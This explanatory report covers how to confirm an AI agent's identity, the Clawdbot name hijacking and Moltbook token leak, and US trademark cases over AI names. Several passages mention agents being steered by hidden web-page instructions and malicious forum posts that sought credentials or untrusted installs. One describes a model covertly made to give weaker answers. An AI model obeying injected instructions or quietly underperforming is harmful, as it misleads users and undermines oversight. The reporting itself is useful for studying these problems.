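# Confirming which AI agent or model you are dealing with

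## What it means to confirm an AI agent's identity

An AI agent is a program that uses a trained AI model to act for someone, for example by browsing, buying, filling in forms or sending messages. Confirming an agent's identity means using evidence to check what the agent is and who is responsible for it. Shops and banks have long checked people's identities with passwords, cards and handwritten signatures. Those methods assume that whoever sends a request is also the person who wants the goods, but an agent sends requests for someone else. An agent may also involve several companies, such as one whose name it carries, another that trained the model and a third that owns the computers it runs on.

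Suppose a shop's website receives a request for two kettles with the line "Larkfield Assistant, ordering for Ms Okafor". The shop knows Larkfield as a software company, but it does not know whether Larkfield has anything to do with this request, since anybody can type that line. Birch (2026), writing for Nordic merchants in *Trust Me, I’m an Agent*, treats how to know who placed the next order as the key question for anyone who sells online. Birch cites Meta's figure that purchases through its agent Muse average more than $200.

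### Four questions in one

"Who is this?" combines at least four questions about an AI agent: whose name it bears, which person or company runs it and answers for what it does, which model produces its decisions, and on whose authority it acts and how far that authority extends. For example, Ms Okafor may have asked the agent for two kettles, one, or none.

Other writers divide identity a little differently. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, asks who runs the agent, which particular agent is calling, who asked it to act and what that person allowed. This list omits the model, which a shop selling kettles probably doesn't need to know. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of about 80 sources, include the model and distinguish it from the agent (the model as configured with instructions and tools), the workload (one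 running copy on one machine) and delegated authority. The right level of detail depends partly on what an investigator will want to know later. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed identifiers for single instances, such as one chat session.

Confirming one part of a model's identity, such as which company released it, does not confirm the rest, such as which model it was built from. In March 2026 Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, released Composer 2 as its own model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese* (2026) reported that Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese lab Moonshot, which Cursor had not mentioned at launch. This became public only after Moonshot employees looked into the model. A Cursor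 employee said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the pretraining, and a co-founder conceded that leaving Kimi out of the announcement was "a miss". Moonshot's statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), said that Cursor accessed Kimi through Fireworks AI, which hosted it, under an authorised commercial partnership. No one was impersonated, but a programmer who had confirmed that Composer 2 came from Cursor would still not have known that Moonshot and Fireworks were involved.

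Identifying an agent's operator also doesn't establish what the agent is authorised to do, as Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity shows. Perplexity's browser, Comet, contains an agent that can shop inside the user's own Amazon account. According to the law firm Cooley's note on the case, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, for instance in the short text label that browsers send with each request. Amazon alleged that Comet did not do this, and that Amazon could not tell Comet's activity from a human customer's. In March 2026 a district court barred the agent from Amazon's site on the ground that Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

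On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated that order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the agent takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Because Perplexity never contacts Amazon's servers directly, the judges concluded that the user "accessed" Amazon's computers. The agent could not have done so because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to the opinion quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Everyone in the case knew the agent's name and maker by then, but the two courts still disagreed about whose act the shopping was. The ruling concerns a preliminary order under two anti-hacking statutes and leaves contract and tort claims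 open, and the outcome might differ for an agent whose maker's servers contact the shop directly.

The shop can also have the reverse problem, where it sees an account holder's authority but no operator. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards institute, describes how people now commonly give their own passwords to agents. The agent then logs in as the customer, and the site may struggle to detect that it is dealing with software. Loosemore advises treating a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, but not as proof that a human took the action.

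### Why software is hard to recognise

Software has no equivalent of a face or fingerprints, which stay with one person everywhere. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone who holds a model file, a packaged program or an access key can copy it any number of times, and that each copy is cryptographically identical to the original. Many agents also keep no memory between jobs, so a shop cannot test such an agent by asking about last week's order.

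The shop also can't rely on how the agent answers, because the same model gives different answers to the same question. Some of this variation is deliberate, since models normally pick each next word partly at random, but some remains even when the randomness is off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a single Qwen model 1,000 times. At a setting that should make it always choose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), the model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

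The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds numbers, so one customer's answer depends on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant routines so that group size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines were slower (a separate test job took 42 seconds instead of 26), and customers cannot make a provider adopt them, so for customers a changed answer is weak evidence of a changed model.

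The model behind a product can change while the product's name stays the same. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models, and an automatic router chose among them. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Fortune (2025) that he believed the router sometimes split a single query between models, though he could not confirm it. A month after the launch, paying ChatGPT users complained that the service was moving sensitive conversations to a more cautious model without telling them, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI faces backlash over secret ChatGPT model switching* (2025).

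A company can change a deployment, meaning the model as it actually serves it, in ways users cannot see, even if it discloses the change somewhere. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes one such disclosure, a paragraph in the 319-page document that accompanied the model's release in June 2026. Fable 5 openly passed users to a weaker model for requests about cybersecurity and biology. For requests about building frontier AI systems, it kept answering, but with hidden measures that made its answers less effective. Anthropic expected these measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, it apologised within about a day and dropped the secrecy. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to a company statement that Willison quotes. The model's name and operator were correct throughout, so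 a user who checked both would not have learned about the weakened answers.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

Because appearance and manner cannot confirm an agent's identity, engineers rely on secrets. The basic tool is a pair of keys, which are very large, mathematically related numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key with everyone. A computer can use the private key and a message to calculate another number, called a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but cannot use that key to produce signatures.

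To take an example with very small numbers, suppose Larkfield publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. Its agent's order reads "Two kettles to 14 Mill Lane". Say a hash function, which is a public procedure for turning any text into a number, turns the order into 4, though real hashes run to dozens of digits. Larkfield's software raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature, which the software sends with the order. The shop raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. It then hashes the order itself, also gets 4, and accepts the message because the two numbers match.

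Now somebody along the way changes "two" to "twenty" and leaves the signature alone. The hash of the new text is, say, 9. The signature still leads back to 4, so the message fails. The shop can tell that something is wrong, though not whether the text changed after signing or the signer never had Larkfield's key. To sign the altered order properly, the meddler would need the 7. With toy numbers that is easy to find, because 33 is plainly 3 times 11 and the private number follows from the two factors. A common size of real key uses a number of 617 digits, which nobody knows how to factor in any practical time. (This is the RSA scheme, without the safeguards that working systems add.)

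A valid signature does not prove that the agent itself sent the request. Someone who copies a signed order can send it again later, and the signature will still verify. To prevent this, designers have the agent sign the time and a one-off number along with each request. Anyone who steals the private key can also sign as Larkfield, which is one reason stolen agent credentials matter so much. Many agents do not sign their requests at all. Instead they carry an API key or a "bearer token", a string of characters that gives whoever presents it access to a service, and NIST notes that such strings do not prove identity. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6% for the share of organisations that run their agents on shared API keys.

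The shop also needs to know that the public key it has for Larkfield is really Larkfield's, because an impostor can generate a key pair and label the public key "Larkfield". A certificate addresses this problem. It is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party, which on the web is usually a domain such as larkfield.example. A certificate authority, an organisation that issues such statements, signs the certificate with its own private key. To check that signature, the shop needs the authority's public key, which may itself require a certificate from another authority. This chain is usually short and ends at a root certificate, which no higher authority has signed. The shop's software can check the signatures below the root mathematically. It accepts the root itself, known as the root of trust, because the maker of its browser or operating system decided that the organisation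 behind it was careful and honest and added it to a list of trusted roots.

An ordinary web certificate also shows only that the applicant controlled the domain when the authority checked. Whoever owned larkfield-orders.example could get a valid certificate for it as easily as the owner of larkfield.example could for theirs. If a key leaks, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires, but this helps only those who learn of the revocation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warned that agent identity schemes built on these authorities inherit their faults.

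### Authentication, attestation and authorisation

Authentication, attestation and authorisation are different checks. Authentication establishes that a party is the one it claims to be. When the shop checks the signature on the kettle order and follows the certificate up to a root, it authenticates the holder of Larkfield's key. Attestation is signed evidence, from a third party or a chip, about what software is running. Authorisation is permission to act. In this case, it covers whether Ms Okafor allowed this purchase, up to what price and until when.

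Attestation, the least familiar of these, means checking a program's properties before giving it an identity. Otsuka and colleagues describe a system called SPIRE, which companies use to give identities to their own programs. Before SPIRE issues a certificate to a program, a helper on the same machine compares the program's user account, a digest of its packaged code and other properties with a register. A rogue program on that machine therefore cannot get another program's identity just by asking for it. But if the packaged code sends its questions to a model on another company's servers, as many agents do, the attestation does not cover that model. Otsuka and colleagues argue more generally that current mechanisms authenticate the "container" of an identity but not the model, its instructions or what it will do next.

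An agent can easily pass one check and fail another. Larkfield's genuine agent, with a valid signature, might order twenty kettles that nobody authorised because a web page it read contained hidden instructions to do so. An agent with Ms Okafor's password might buy exactly what she asked for without the shop knowing that an agent was involved. The OpenID Foundation has proposed a better arrangement, in which a token names the user and the agent in separate fields so that the shop can see both. This works for a single handover from user to agent, but when that agent passes the job to a second and the second to a third, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for tracing the permission back to the person who gave it.

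Standards bodies are at an early stage of this work. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, treats identification, authentication and authorisation as separate principles and asks the public how each should apply to agents. It drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The paper's proposed project covers agents inside a company that controls both the agents and the systems they use. It defers work on external agents from untrusted sources, such as the one that sent the kettle order.

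### Who needs the check

The shop loses goods or money if it ships an order that the supposed customer disowns, or if it turns away a real customer whose agent looked suspicious. Banks are also at risk. *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that six large banks warned in September 2026 of fraud, privacy and payment risks from shopping agents. By November, Visa and J.P. Morgan's Kinexys were among the firms piloting "know-your-agent" controls, according to *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026).

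A user who mistakes an impostor for Larkfield's agent may give it a password or a card number. A user who reaches the right operator but the wrong model loses less dramatically, by paying for better answers than they get, perhaps for months. An agent that deals with other agents can incur the same losses faster, because it may pass on private data or accept a false instruction with no person watching.

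Researchers need to confirm the model far more than the operator. A paper's findings about a named model are reliable only if the experiments used that model, and researchers who buy access through a reseller may receive a different one from the one advertised. If a colleague repeats the experiment and gets a different result, the cause might be a substituted model, an update behind the same name or, as in the example of Feynman's birthplace, a busier server.

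## Clawdbot and Moltbook: a name and an agent network without identity checks

Within a few days at the end of January 2026, strangers took over the name of a popular AI agent, and a website where thousands of such agents posted messages publicly exposed the agents' access tokens. Both incidents involved an open-source agent that most people knew by then as Clawdbot. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger had started it as a weekend project two months earlier. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and sends its questions to whichever AI model the user has chosen.

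### A name changes hands

In OpenClaw's *Introducing OpenClaw*, Steinberger says the name came from "Clawd", a pun on Claude, Anthropic's model. He recalls there that Anthropic's lawyers "politely asked us to reconsider", though at the time he wrote on X that Anthropic had forced him to rename the account. Secure Your Trademark's *Anthropic Forces “Clawdbot” to Rebrand as “Moltbot”* reports that he asked whether he could drop the "d" and learned that he could not. A few days earlier, he had said on a podcast that he had found "no trademark for this". But searching for an identical name isn't enough, because the legal test is whether people would probably confuse the source of the two products.

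On 27 January Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot, after the way lobsters shed their shells. This meant giving up the old account names on X and on GitHub, the site where programmers publish code. According to Malwarebytes' *Clawdbot’s rename to Moltbot sparks impersonation campaign* (2026), people who had been watching the change took both names within seconds of their release. They didn't need to steal a password, because X and GitHub allow only one account to hold a name at a time but let the holder change. Existing links and articles that mention the name don't change when its holder does.

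Scammers also launched a cryptocurrency called $CLAWD during the change. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian university research centre, puts its peak market capitalisation at US$16 million. Market capitalisation is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, so buyers may have paid much less in total. Steinberger called the token a scam and said he would "never do a coin".

Malwarebytes, a security company, then found three lookalike web domains and a copy of the project's code on GitHub. The copy used the name Clawbot, which Anthropic had refused to let Steinberger use. A polished website listed Steinberger as its author in its hidden metadata, linked to his real profiles, and advertised the genuine project's 61,500 "stars" (a GitHub measure of popularity). It also carried a warning about cryptocurrency scams. Some of its links led to the real documentation and others to the copy,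 so a visitor who tried one or two might have found nothing wrong.

The copied code contained no malware, and Malwarebytes found that it worked just like the original, so a user who inspected it before installing it would have found nothing wrong. Anyone who installed the copy would give it access to their chat accounts and paid AI services, and whoever controlled the copy could later send out a harmful update. Malwarebytes believes this was the plan, but that is an inference, since it saw no harmful update. The false credit to Steinberger and the selective links do make it hard to doubt that the deception was deliberate.

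Malwarebytes advised users to check which GitHub organisation owns a project, bookmark the official page and be more careful while a project is changing its name. Checking the organisation works only for users who already know the right one. In late January the right one was "moltbot", a name only a few days old, while the fake project used an organisation name that looked more like the one people had known for weeks.

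The name Moltbot lasted three days. Before announcing the third name, OpenClaw, Steinberger ran trademark searches, bought the domains and wrote the code to move users across.

### Tokens that anyone could copy

Moltbook opened on 28 January, the day after the first renaming. Its creator, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, meant it as a forum like Reddit on which only AI agents could post, comment and vote, while people could only read. Most of the agents ran on Steinberger's software. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours. Their posts about machine consciousness and a religion based on crustaceans made international news.

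Schlicht said that AI had written the site's code and that he had written none of it. On 31 January, researchers from the cloud security company Wiz, browsing as ordinary visitors, found within minutes that they could read and change the whole database without logging in. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database held about 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some conversations included working credentials for other companies' services, such as OpenAI's. Gizmodo reported that the hacker Jameson O'Reilly found the exposed tokens independently.

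These were bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Moltbook gave each agent a token when it registered, and the agent sent that token with every post. The site looked up the token and published the post under the matching account's name. Wiz concluded that anyone with an agent's token could fully impersonate that agent, and the exposed tokens included those of the site's best-known agents. The rightful owner's token would also keep working, so the owner might not notice until they saw an unfamiliar post.

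Moltbook kept these tokens in readable form, so anyone with a copy of the table could impersonate an agent. A site that checks digital signatures, as some of the schemes described later do, can instead store public keys, which do not need to be secret. Signatures would not have protected Moltbook completely, because strangers could also write to the database and so change an agent's posts without logging in as that agent. Wiz confirmed this by editing a live post.

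### No test for being an AI

The database also listed about 17,000 owners for the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 agents each. The average is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had, because Moltbook set no limit on registrations and one person with a short script could create any number of them. Most of the registered agents may never have done anything. Li counted 55,932 agents that posted or commented over fourteen days, less than 4% of those registered.

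Even when its rightful owner used it, a token showed only which account was posting. It did not show that an AI was involved, because a person's script can send the site the same message as an agent. Wiz found that Moltbook had no mechanism for telling the two apart, and Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, made the same point to Fortune (2026). Shops worry about the opposite problem, agents that pass for people.

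In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) describes two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, that it thinks were probably run by one person. On 31 January they published 7,179 posts, including 4,999 in a single minute. Most of the posts carried the slogan "AI Agents United – No more humans". A reader who believed that every Moltbook account was a separate AI agent could have mistaken them for thousands of machines turning against humanity.

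Such posts matter because other agents read them, and some of those agents can run commands on their owners' computers. In a sample of 228,684 posts, 10a Labs classified 3,378 as malicious, including attempts to collect credentials or to get agents to install untrusted software. It did not measure how many agents obeyed.

In early February Moltbook added a reverse CAPTCHA, a puzzle that a language model can solve quickly but a person cannot. 10a Labs notes that people can still get past it by hand or with a model's help. Even a perfect puzzle would show only that a model was available when the post went up. Owners can dictate a post word for word, and they also write the files that set an agent's personality and the subjects it discusses.

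Li used the times of agents' posts to try to work out afterwards which agents had acted on their own. Steinberger's software wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while prompting from a person should make the gaps uneven. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give about 1.3. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, 54.8% scored above 1 and the rest were in between.

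These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. A script that a person runs on a timer would count as autonomous, and an agent that posts only when something interests it might count as human-influenced. Li compared the timing scores with the content of the posts and with the owners' profiles, and found no significant association with either. The main remaining support for the method is an outage in early February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. But Li describes the outage inconsistently, saying in one place that the human-influenced agents returned first, making up 87.7% of authors in the first six hours, and in another that the regular agents resumed before people did. It is safer to read the 54.8% as the share of accounts with irregular timing.

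Other research on Moltbook has the same uncertainty. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not check whether all the accounts were non-human, and limits its conclusions to text that looks agent-like. Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, describe the site as "exclusively populated by AI agents" and analyse over 4 million posts from about 185,000 of them. They find that activity and attention on Moltbook follow many of the same statistical patterns found in human communities, which would be less surprising if people had written or prompted many of the posts.

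### Which questions went unanswered

People relied on Clawdbot's name, which changed hands, while Moltbook relied on secrets that leaked. Of the four questions about an agent's identity (its name, its operator, its model and its authority), the Clawdbot incident mainly put the operator in doubt. The old accounts still had the name Clawdbot, but followers could no longer take it to mean that Steinberger was in charge. Checking the agent's authority would not have exposed an impostor, because a user who installed the copy would have given it real permission to read messages and run commands. The name had never been a reliable guide to the model either. It was a pun on Claude, but users could connect the agent to other companies' models, and the release that introduced the name OpenClaw added support for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and a model from Xiaomi.

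After the Moltbook leak, a post under any agent's name was no longer good evidence that the agent's owner had authorised it. The site had never checked which model was behind an agent, or whether there was one. Owners claimed their agents by posting on X, so even before the leak, the link between agent and owner was only as reliable as an X account. Steinberger had lost his project's X name the day before Moltbook opened.

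Outsiders documented both problems. People who followed the old Clawdbot accounts got no automatic warning that the accounts had changed hands, and Wiz had to tell Moltbook about the problem with its database.

### Repairs and later history

Wiz contacted Schlicht at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last gap at 01:00 the next morning after several rounds of fixes. The first fix protected the tokens, but strangers could still edit posts for more than an hour afterwards. Closing the database did not invalidate any tokens that had already been copied, so Moltbook reset every token. According to Li, the shutdown lasted about 44 hours. The new tokens protect only later posts, and Wiz warned that the exposure cast doubt on all posts, votes and reputation scores from before the repair.

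Meta announced in March that it was buying Moltbook and hiring Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr, the Associated Press reported in *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* quotes a Meta spokesperson praising the site's "always-on directory" of agents. A forum commenter, 3rodents, quoted another Meta statement describing a registry of agents "verified and tethered to human owners", and wondered what the verification was, having found only a login through Twitter (now X). By early June the site claimed almost 2.9 million registered agents and labelled about 207,000 of them, or 7%, "human-verified". That label is about an agent's owner and does not identify the model.

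OpenClaw has kept its third name. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, and in July the project became a non-profit foundation with paid staff. OpenClaw's *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation* claims that users create 4.5 million new agents a week. The foundation has also brought companies that use the software into working groups on common standards, including one on agent identity and another on agent profiles.

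## How courts decide whether AI brand names confuse people

Steinberger gave up the name Clawdbot when Anthropic complained, so no judge had to decide whether people would mistake his agent for an Anthropic product. Between July 2025 and April 2026, federal judges in California ruled on three other AI names, all in cases involving OpenAI. OpenAI won the dispute over its own name but lost preliminary rulings over "Cameo", a feature of its video generator, and "io", the brand of a planned device.

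A company that sues for trademark infringement in the US must show that it owns a valid mark, meaning a name or logo that identifies where a product comes from, and that the defendant's use of a similar mark is likely to confuse buyers. In California and the other western states of the Ninth Circuit, judges assess likelihood of confusion with eight factors, called the Sleekcraft factors after a 1979 case about two brands of boat, Slickcraft and Sleekcraft.

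| Factor | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Strength of the mark | How far the name is from a plain description of the product; press coverage and public recognition |
| Relatedness of the goods | Whether the same people buy both products, or the products do similar jobs |
| Similarity of the marks | How the names look and sound, and what they mean |
| Actual confusion | Misdirected customer enquiries, mistaken tags on social media, surveys |
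| Marketing channels | Overlap in customers and in how the companies advertise |
| Type of goods and buyers' care | Price, buyers' expertise, and whether a sensible buyer would take time to tell the products apart |
| Defendant's intent | Emails and meetings showing that the defendant knew of the mark when it chose the name |
| Likely expansion | Either company's plans to enter the other's market |

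Strong evidence on a few of these factors can be enough, since judges do not simply add them up. In the first ruling in the Cameo case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Application for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), Judge Eumi Lee quoted earlier case law calling the factors "an adaptable proxy for consumer confusion, not a rote checklist".

The strength of a trademark depends partly on what kind of word it is. Invented words and ordinary words with no connection to the product get the most protection. Suggestive names, which buyers need some imagination to connect with the product, also get protection. Generic names get none, and descriptive names get it only once buyers associate the name with one company, an association lawyers call secondary meaning.

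Confusion can also be forward or reverse. In forward confusion, buyers think a newcomer's product comes from the older company or has its approval. In reverse confusion, the newcomer is so much better known that the older company's customers think they are dealing with the newcomer. Cameo alleged both kinds against OpenAI, while IYO, the company that objected to the name "io", relied only on reverse confusion.

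### What a confusion survey measures

Soon after a launch, few companies can point to many customers who were actually confused, so some commission a survey. In an invented example, Larkfield, the software company from the kettle order, objects to a rival's shopping agent called Larkfeld. A researcher shows 200 likely buyers the rival's web page and asks who makes the agent, and 56 (28%) answer Larkfield.

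That figure means little by itself, because some people guess and others may name Larkfield only because they have heard of no other maker of shopping agents. The researcher therefore shows another 200 people the same page with a control name, Brindle, in place of Larkfeld. Of these, 20 (10%) still answer Larkfield, although nothing in the name Brindle suggests it. Subtracting 10% from 28% gives net confusion of 18%, the researcher's estimate of how much confusion the disputed name causes.

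The result depends on which control name is used and who takes the survey. If the control name also resembled Larkfield, it would confuse more people in the second group, and the subtraction would hide some of the effect. Someone who would never buy a shopping agent has little reason to read the page carefully.

### OpenAI v. Open Artificial Intelligence

Guy Ravine bought the domain open.ai in March 2015, nine months before OpenAI announced its founding, and applied to register "Open AI" as a trademark within a day of that announcement. By the time OpenAI sued him in 2023, both sides agreed that customers were confusing the two names, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not need to apply the eight factors. Her July 2025 ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*, depended on who owned a valid mark.

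The judge cancelled Ravine's registration for fraud. The trademark office had refused his first application because his website showed only a promise of an upcoming announcement. He then submitted a picture of a message board called Hub and declared that it had been in use since the original filing date, though he had only just released it. The comments in the picture came from his own employee.

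OpenAI accepted that its name is descriptive, so the remaining question was whether the name had acquired secondary meaning. Gonzalez Rogers found that the name had done so by November 2022, when Ravine launched an image generator. OpenAI's image generator, Dall-E 2, had 3 million users that month, while one of Ravine's earlier tools had attracted at most 37 users in the US. She reasoned that even if Ravine had used the name first, he had used it for message boards, which gave him no right to follow OpenAI into image generation.

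Neither side had commissioned a consumer survey for the case. Ravine cited an internal OpenAI survey that found low awareness of the brand in 2023, but the judge dismissed it because the respondents included people who had never used or heard of OpenAI's products. OpenAI's expert calculated that 60% of those who had used one of the products recognised the company. Courts regard that level of recognition as ample, though it means 40% did not recognise the maker of a product they had used.

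The judge permanently barred Ravine from using the name for AI products, including as a domain or social media handle. She also ordered domain registrars and web hosts to let open.ai show only a suspension notice. Mixon (2025) recounts in *Will the Real OpenAI Please Stand Up?* that before the order, Ravine for a time redirected open.ai to OpenAI's own website. He later put his own image generator there, which misled visitors who had learned that the address led to OpenAI, and no certificate would have revealed the problem.

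The ruling applies only in the US. In July 2026 OpenAI lost an appeal against the EU's refusal to register its name, according to LRT's *ES teismas atmetė „OpenAI“ prekių ženklo registracijos paraišką* (2026).

### Cameo v. OpenAI

Cameo has sold personal video messages from celebrities since 2017. On 30 September 2025 OpenAI announced a feature, also called "Cameo", for its video generator, Sora. The feature let people put their own likeness, or that of a celebrity who had opted in, into generated videos. Cameo sued OpenAI in October, and on 21 November Judge Lee granted a temporary restraining order.

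Lee's decision rested mainly on four factors. The names were identical, and Cameo's was at least suggestive. The products overlapped, because a fan could use either to get a birthday greeting from the boxer Jake Paul. The audience for short entertaining videos was the general public, which Lee did not expect to look closely. The evidence of actual confusion was thin (some mistaken tags on social media and at least one misdirected customer enquiry), and she gave it little weight. She treated marketing channels, intent and expansion as neutral.

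OpenAI argued that "cameo" was the dictionary word for what the feature did. Lee replied that the dictionary definitions describe things like a celebrity's brief appearance in a film, whereas Sora users could also insert their friends and pets. She added that if people online now use the word more broadly, they may have picked that up from Cameo's brand.

OpenAI also pointed out that Sora videos of real people carried a Sora watermark. Lee did not think the watermark ruled out confusion, because viewers might assume that Cameo had licensed its name to OpenAI. Cameo argued that OpenAI's well-publicised deals with companies such as Walmart and The Washington Post made such a licence easy to believe. Similarly, people could read a label that correctly names an AI agent's operator and still be wrong about which companies are the operator's partners.

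The accompanying *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2025) also barred lookalike names such as "Kameo", and OpenAI renamed the feature "Characters". On 14 February 2026 Lee extended the ban for as long as the lawsuit lasts. In November she had found too little evidence about OpenAI's marketing, but by February she had concluded that the company was using "a nearly identical marketing strategy", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI appealed, but closed Sora in March and withdrew the appeal in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Drops Appeal of ‘Cameo’ Trademark Ban After Sora Shutdown* (2026). No higher court has therefore reviewed Lee's reasoning.

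### IYO v. IO Products

IYO developed an earpiece, priced from $999, that lets people talk to AI software instead of using a screen. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying Io Products, a hardware company co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion. The two sides already knew each other. *When AI Meets Trademark Law* (Sneath, 2026) describes an email in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told IYO's founder that he was working on "something competitive" called io. IYO had also fitted seven of Io's people with demonstration devices a few weeks before the announcement.

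IYO sued on 9 June and obtained a restraining order on 20 June. OpenAI appealed, arguing that the case was premature because it would have no product to sell for at least a year. Three judges of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disagreed in *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc* (2025). They reasoned that advertising under a confusing name can infringe a trademark without any sale, and that OpenAI had made its announcement video to build anticipation for the device. They also held that the launch was close enough for IYO to sue even if the video did not count as advertising.

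The appeal judges put most weight on how similar the names were and how closely related the products were. "IO" and "IYO" differ by one letter and sound identical, and both companies promised a more natural way to use AI than an ordinary computer. To judge strength in a case of reverse confusion, courts compare how distinctive the older name is with how famous the newer one has become, and both were strong here. Because nobody had bought an io device, the judges accepted the reactions of IYO's investors as a partial "proxy" for those of consumers. The ruling sets no precedent and covers only products similar to IYO's.

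In February 2026 OpenAI said it would not use the name after all. Judge Trina Thompson still imposed an injunction in April, because she was not convinced the change was permanent. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using 'io' Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026) reports that she saw a "red flag" in a promise that seemed to last only until January 2027, about a month before the device might launch. IYO had also found that a company called Weynorth Limited had filed eight trademark applications for similar names, and OpenAI had not said whether it was connected to that company.

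IYO now also had a survey. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) reports that the survey found total confusion of 62.3% and net confusion of 24%, and that IYO argued courts usually require 15%. The difference implies that about 38% of the control group also gave a "confused" answer, so more than half of the 62.3% had nothing to do with the disputed name.

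OpenAI objected that the survey left out its own name and logo. This objection is reasonable for people looking at an OpenAI device, but weaker for people looking at IYO's, which would not carry OpenAI's logo. OpenAI also argued that over 35% of respondents had household incomes below $50,000, which made them unlikely to buy a $999 earpiece. Thompson acknowledged that this might be an error, but OpenAI had offered no survey of its own, and the standard of evidence before a trial is low. She did not decide whether the method was accurate, and found that actual confusion slightly favoured IYO. The survey therefore supports the injunction less strongly than its 62.3% figure suggests.

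Five other factors favoured IYO. The likelihood of expansion was neutral, and so was buyers' care, since people who pay $999, attend a custom fitting and book an ear-cleaning appointment are probably careful about what they buy. According to 杨's article *OpenAI遭商标侵权诉讼，"Astra"名称引发法律纠纷*, the parties settled in July 2026, so no trial tested these findings. The article described the Cameo case as still pending in October.

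### What the test offers for identifying agents

In trademark cases, courts start with what people believe and allow for how closely they look, whether they are glancing at a video or buying a fitted earpiece. When software checks a digital signature, the result doesn't depend on what the user believes. The trademark test is useful for judging agent identity schemes because a correct label protects only people who notice and understand it. Researchers have measured whether people notice such labels in an experiment on the company names that the Chrome browser used to display.

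Trademark confusion is about a product's commercial source. A judge would probably find no such confusion over Composer 2, the coding model that Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi, because the product did come from Cursor. The same goes for a company that switches between its own models under one name. But if a reseller sold another company's model as GPT-5, the name would mislead customers about the source as well as the model.

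Recent lawsuits concern the names of models. In October 2026 TradeSun, a California software company that has used the name Astra since 2021, sued OpenAI over GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI called the complaint baseless. A software company called Mythos has sued Anthropic in Virginia over Anthropic's model of the same name, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Mythos Infringes Software Co.'s TM, Suit Says*. According to 杨, TradeSun claims, among other things, that customers will think its product runs on OpenAI's models. A court could count that mistake as confusion, but only because it implies a link between the two companies, so nobody would have to establish which model TradeSun's product uses.

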